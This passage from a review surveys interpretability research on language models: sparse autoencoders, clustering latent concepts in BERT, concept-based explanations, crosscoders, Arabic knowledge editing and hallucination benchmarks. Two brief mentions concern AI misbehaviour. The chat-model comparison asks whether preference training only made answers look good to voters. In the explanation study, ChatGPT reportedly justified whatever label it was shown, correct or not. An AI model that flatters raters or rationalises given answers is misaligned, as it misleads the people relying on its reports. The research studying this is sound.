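Here φ(x) is the original representation and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, with ReLU replacing negative values by zero. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, a list of numbers as long as the representation, and adding up the active directions should nearly reproduce the original. W, b_d and b_e are also learned. There are many more features than neurons, but only a few should be active for any one word, so each feature is more likely to stand for one thing.

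Features do seem easier to interpret than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents sparse autoencoders as a principled way to break representations into interpretable parts.

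However, features have no clear advantage over neurons in tests of whether a model uses them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests, among other things, how well different methods locate the variables a model uses in a task. The test changes a concept in the units that a method proposes and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns where a specified variable is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also defends the use of neurons, arguing that relatively few are involved in a given computation.

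Features also have a practical drawback, because training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same model can produce different features, while the model's neurons stay the same. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that a suitable design can reach 0.80 on their measure of agreement between runs, and they want researchers to report such figures routinely. Features are probably the better choice for browsing a model for concepts nobody thought to look for, but the benchmark gives little reason to prefer them to neurons for finding and changing a known property such as tense.

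Researchers can't use Linguistic Correlation Analysis for that kind of browsing because it needs a text with every word already labeled. Durrani and colleagues later turned to clustering representations, which doesn't need labels.

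## Latent concepts and the work on current language models

A probing classifier trained on part-of-speech labels can't show whether a network separates land animals from sea animals, because "horse" and "whale" are both nouns. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, including Durrani, therefore first used a program to group words by their representations, and people then tried to say what the words in each group had in common. The team called these groups latent concepts and found that BERT separates land, sea and flying animals.

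### Clustering and labelling

The team ran 250,000 sentences of news text through BERT and kept the representations of about 210,000 words in context. They left out function words such as "the", words that occurred only once, and very frequent words. They then clustered the words separately for each layer.

In hierarchical clustering, every word starts as its own cluster. The program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. For clusters A and B, with |A| and |B| members and average representations μ_A and μ_B, the added spread is

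Δ(A, B) = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

Suppose each representation had only two numbers, with "Monday" at (1, 2), "Friday" at (1, 3) and "river" at (6, 2). Merging "Monday" and "Friday" adds 0.5, while merging "Monday" and "river" adds 12.5, so the program merges the two days first. It stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer. The team chose this number by trial because two standard methods gave unreliable results.

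Three annotators looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged whether each cluster was meaningful and whether it would still be meaningful if merged with its nearest neighbour in the tree. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.61 on the first question and 0.64 on the second. They found 243 clusters (87%) meaningful and used 174 different labels, 152 of them about meaning. People can often find something that unrelated words have in common, so a control with randomly grouped words would make the 87% easier to interpret.

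Some distinctions were finer than any standard set of grammatical labels. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages and its neighbour contained those used for money, while a part-of-speech tagger labels both "cardinal number". Another cluster grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline that praised welfare staff for spotting an error in benefits. Nothing in that headline refers to women, so the association must come from BERT's training text.

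To compare the clusters with grammar, the team tagged every word automatically and counted a cluster as a match if at least 90% of its words had the same tag. In the last layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech. The share rose to 50% when the team merged the tags into nine broad ones, which means that many of the unmatched clusters had mixed closely related tags, such as those for singular and plural nouns.

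The new labels also helped find neurons. Linguistic Correlation Analysis needed 74 neurons to identify names of people in general, but only 19 for the narrower concept of Muslim names. None of this shows that BERT uses the clusters when it makes a prediction.

### Matching clusters automatically

Labelling by hand was too slow for comparing many models or layers. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, introduced ConceptX, which automates the comparison. It tags words for many properties, including endings, capital letters, grammar and categories of meaning from dictionaries. A cluster C matches a human category H if

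|C ∩ H| / |C| ≥ θ, with θ = 0.9

A cluster of 50 different words matches if 46 of them (92%) are past-tense verbs, but not if only 44 (88%) are. (The printed formula divides by the size of H instead. This is probably a slip, since a cluster would then need to contain 90% of all past-tense verbs to match.) A high threshold makes each match more trustworthy, but it also excludes coherent clusters that span several categories, such as a cluster of verbs about thinking in several forms.

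Across seven models, the share of matching clusters ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, with BERT at 47.2%. The multilingual models split words into smaller pieces, and many of their clusters contain words that just share a string of letters, so their high scores don't necessarily mean that they encode more grammar. XLNet also does better than BERT on a standard set of language tasks, despite its lower score here. Combining three categories could explain most of the unmatched clusters.

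In most of the models, spelling and dictionary categories matched best in the lower layers and grammar in the middle and higher ones. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) used the same kind of comparison to study how training a model for a particular task changes it. The lower layers kept their general concepts, while some concepts in the higher layers became associated with one of the task's answers. Durrani and colleagues used these concepts to generate adversarial triggers, words that change a model's prediction when added to the input. The triggers give some evidence that the concepts affect predictions, evidence that matching clusters to categories can't provide.

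*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey from outside the group, relates its own definition of a concept to the one in the group's BERT study.

### The costs of clustering and labelling

Hierarchical clustering needs the distance between every pair of words, which means about 30 billion distances for 245,000 words. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, tried K-Means instead, which doesn't compare every pair. It starts with K centres, assigns each word to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats until the centres stop moving.

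They tested both methods on a BERT model trained to label parts of speech, and raised the matching threshold to 95%. They also measured coverage, the share of part-of-speech tags that matched at least one cluster:

| Method | Words | Clusters that match a tag | Tags covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| K-Means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| K-Means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

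K-Means needed about 14 GB of memory to cluster 906,000 words, while hierarchical clustering needed 450 GB for 245,000. K-Means's lower memory use made it practical to study Llama-2-7B, a much larger model than BERT. In one of Llama-2-7B's middle layers, 27.5% of the clusters matched a part of speech.

A method scores well on the test by finding categories that linguists already have, although the clustering was meant to find others. K-Means also tends to produce round clusters, whereas the BERT study had found irregular ones. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), which Sajjad worked on without Durrani, Yu, Garg and colleagues write that K-Means may give less coherent concepts than hierarchical clustering. Their alternative learns a fixed "codebook" of concepts and needs about as much computation as K-Means. The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because a cluster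 of nouns with unrelated meanings would still match a tag perfectly.

To reduce the cost of labelling, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, had ChatGPT label the clusters. They report that its labels were accurate and richer in meaning than the human ones. The team then used ChatGPT to build a set of 39,000 labelled concepts, compared with 279 clusters labelled by hand in the BERT study. But a label can accurately describe the words in a cluster even if the model being studied never uses that cluster.

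### Linking concepts to a prediction

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2023), in *NxPlain*, set out to connect latent concepts to individual predictions. Their web tool does this with Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's score for its prediction, x is the input as a list of numbers, and x′ is a neutral starting point, such as all zeros. The method moves gradually from x′ to x and adds up how strongly the score responds to each number along the way. In one film review, the method ranked "captures" as the most important word. NxPlain then displayed the cluster of positive verbs that contained "captures" in similar contexts.

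Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, with Durrani and Sajjad, developed this into a method called LACOAT. It has four steps:

1. Cluster the representations of the training text.
2. Use Integrated Gradients to find the words that account for half of the total attribution for a new prediction.
3. Use a classifier to assign each of those words to a cluster.
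4. Ask ChatGPT to describe what the cluster and the new sentence have in common.

The third step introduces errors. In BERT's last layer, the classifier predicted the right cluster 84% of the time for parts of speech and 68% for sentiment, though the right one was among its top five predictions at least 94% of the time.

Four people judged explanations of 50 predictions. By majority vote, the cluster was relevant in 48 cases and helped them understand the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's description helped in only 17 cases and made no difference in 29. When Yu and colleagues told ChatGPT which label the model had predicted, it would justify that label whether or not it was correct, so they left the label out.

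These ratings measure whether people find the explanations useful. To test whether the model uses the concepts, Yu and colleagues averaged the representations in the most important cluster and subtracted the result from the representation that RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, uses to classify a sentence. They did the same with random vectors of the same length. MNLI, in the last row, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

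| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the concept | Predictions changed | Changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| MNLI | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

This is the best evidence in these papers that a model uses its latent concepts, but it is weaker than it looks. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters came almost entirely from either positive or negative reviews. Subtracting the average of a positive cluster therefore probably removes much of what marks a review as positive, whatever else the cluster's reviews have in common. So the test doesn't show that the model used a narrower concept, such as praise for the actors. Random vectors are also a weak baseline, because a random direction in 768 dimensions usually has little to do with sentiment. A harder test would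 subtract the average of a different positive cluster and check whether fewer predictions changed.

Subtraction can also remove too much. It takes away the whole concept vector c even from a representation z that contains little of it. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), which compares its own method with LACOAT, uses a projection instead:

z′ = z − (z · c / ‖c‖²) c

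This removes only the part of z that lies along c.

### Comparing two chat models

In *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025), Durrani and his colleagues used a different method to find out what extra training had changed in a chat model. They compared Google's Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained further with SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely than the other. The new version did better on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They wanted to know whether it was more capable or had only learned to give answers that look good to voters.

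They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It takes both models' representations of the same text and computes a single set of feature strengths, fᵢ. It then uses these strengths to reconstruct each model's representation, with a separate direction for each feature in each model:

â_A = b_A + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴬ

â_B = b_B + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴮ

Training penalises long directions, so a feature that is useful only for model B should end up with a direction close to zero in model A. A common way to sort features is by relative length:

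rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

An r near 0 means the feature belongs to model A, an r near 0.5 means both models share it, and an r near 1 means it belongs to model B. If a feature's direction has length 0.1 in Gemma and 1.9 in the SimPO version, r is 0.95, and the feature appears to be new.

Boughorbel and colleagues sorted the features that differed between the models into categories of capability and reported these changes:

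| Category | Change with SimPO |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following | +151.7% |
| Multilingual capabilities | +43.8% |
| Safety mechanisms | +32.8% |
| Model self-reference | −44.1% |
| Hallucination management | −68.5% |

The percentages describe differences in the models' features rather than in their behaviour, so +32.8% doesn't mean that the SimPO version refuses a third more harmful requests, and −68.5% doesn't mean that it makes up 68.5% more facts. The −68.5% does give researchers a reason to test whether the SimPO version hallucinates more, which a higher place on LMArena would not have suggested. The large increase for instruction-following suggests a gain in capability rather than appearance, but only tests of the models' answers could settle the question.

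Crosscoders can also make a shared feature look as if it belongs to only one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* found that the standard type "suffers heavily" from such problems when comparing the base and chat versions of the smaller Gemma 2 2B. A different training rule, BatchTopK, substantially reduced them. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread notes that features exclusive to one model can also be hard to interpret, and proposes setting aside some features for what the models share. Any count of new features therefore depends partly on how the researchers trained the crosscoder.

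### Concepts across languages and in speech

Clustering can also show whether a multilingual model groups words by meaning or by language. Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) introduced two measures in *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces*. CALIGN measures how well concepts in different languages correspond, and COLAP measures how much they overlap. In three multilingual models, concepts were better aligned across languages in the deeper layers, and training on a task increased the alignment. This may help explain why a model trained on a task in one language can often do it in another without further training.

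Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues, including Durrani, extended the method to speech in *From Words to Waves* (2025). They clustered the representations of models trained on speech, on text and on both to see whether speech models form the same kinds of concepts as text models, and whether joint training produces a richer set. They also made an audio version of SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, so that researchers can give speech and text models the same sentences.

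### Editing facts in Arabic

Knowledge editing means changing a particular fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Suppose a country elects a new president and an engineer updates the model in English. The model should then give the new name in Arabic too, and its answers about other countries should stay the same.

In *An Exploration of Knowledge Editing for Arabic* (2025), Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi tested four editing methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, using Arabic translations of two standard test sets. ROME and MEMIT change the model's weights directly. ICE puts the new fact in the prompt, and LTE (Learning to Edit) trains the model in advance to apply new facts given with a question. ROME and MEMIT had trouble carrying an edit from one language to another, while the instruction-based methods were more reliable. Training LTE on Arabic and English together improved both the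 edits and their transfer.

This is a more demanding test than finding aligned clusters. Even when two languages have similar concepts in a model's deeper layers, a change to the weights that corrects an English answer can leave the Arabic one wrong. The same three researchers surveyed the wider field in *Editing Across Languages* (2025), which lists three unsolved problems: transfer between languages, the stability of edits, and the lack of tests for languages with little data.

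### Hallucination and Fanar

Durrani's recent work also includes *AraDiCE* (2025), which tests language models on Arabic dialects and cultural knowledge from the Gulf, Egypt and the Levant. It contains about 45,000 samples that people corrected after machine translation. Models built for Arabic, such as Jais, did better on dialect tasks than general multilingual models but still had trouble identifying, generating and translating dialects.

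In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), including Durrani as last author, turned to models that process both images and text. Their benchmark, M2CQA, uses images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each image comes with true statements and counterfactual ones, which are culturally plausible but don't fit the picture. The statements are in English, standard Arabic and Arabic dialects.

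A model that agrees with everything would get every true statement right. To catch this, the team defined the counterfactual hallucination rate, which counts only the cases where the model has already judged the true statement correctly:

CFHR = (cases where it accepts both the true and the false statement) / (cases where it accepts the true statement)

Suppose a model accepts the true statement for 90 of 100 images and also accepts the false one for 27 of those 90. Its accuracy on true statements is 90%, but its hallucination rate is 27/90, or 30%.

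The rate rose sharply in Arabic, especially in the dialects, even where accuracy on true statements stayed high. Asking the models to reason before answering consistently made the problem worse, while asking for the answer first and then the justification made them more robust. This is surprising because developers often use step-by-step reasoning to make answers more reliable. One possible explanation is that writing longer text gives a model more opportunity to produce a plausible story that the image doesn't support.

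Such errors matter for QCRI's products. Fanar, which Qatar's communications ministry sponsors, had two main language models when the institute described it in a 2025 report. The team trained Fanar Star, with 7 billion parameters, from scratch on nearly a trillion tokens of Arabic, English and computer code. Fanar Prime, with 9 billion, started from Google's Gemma-2 9B and was trained further on the same text. A separate program chooses which model answers each prompt. For religious questions and recent events, Fanar first retrieves relevant documents, and an attribution service helps users check factual claims against sources. Durrani was one of the report's roughly 40 authors, and he has worked on reducing hallucinations in the next version, Fanar 2.0 (March 2026).
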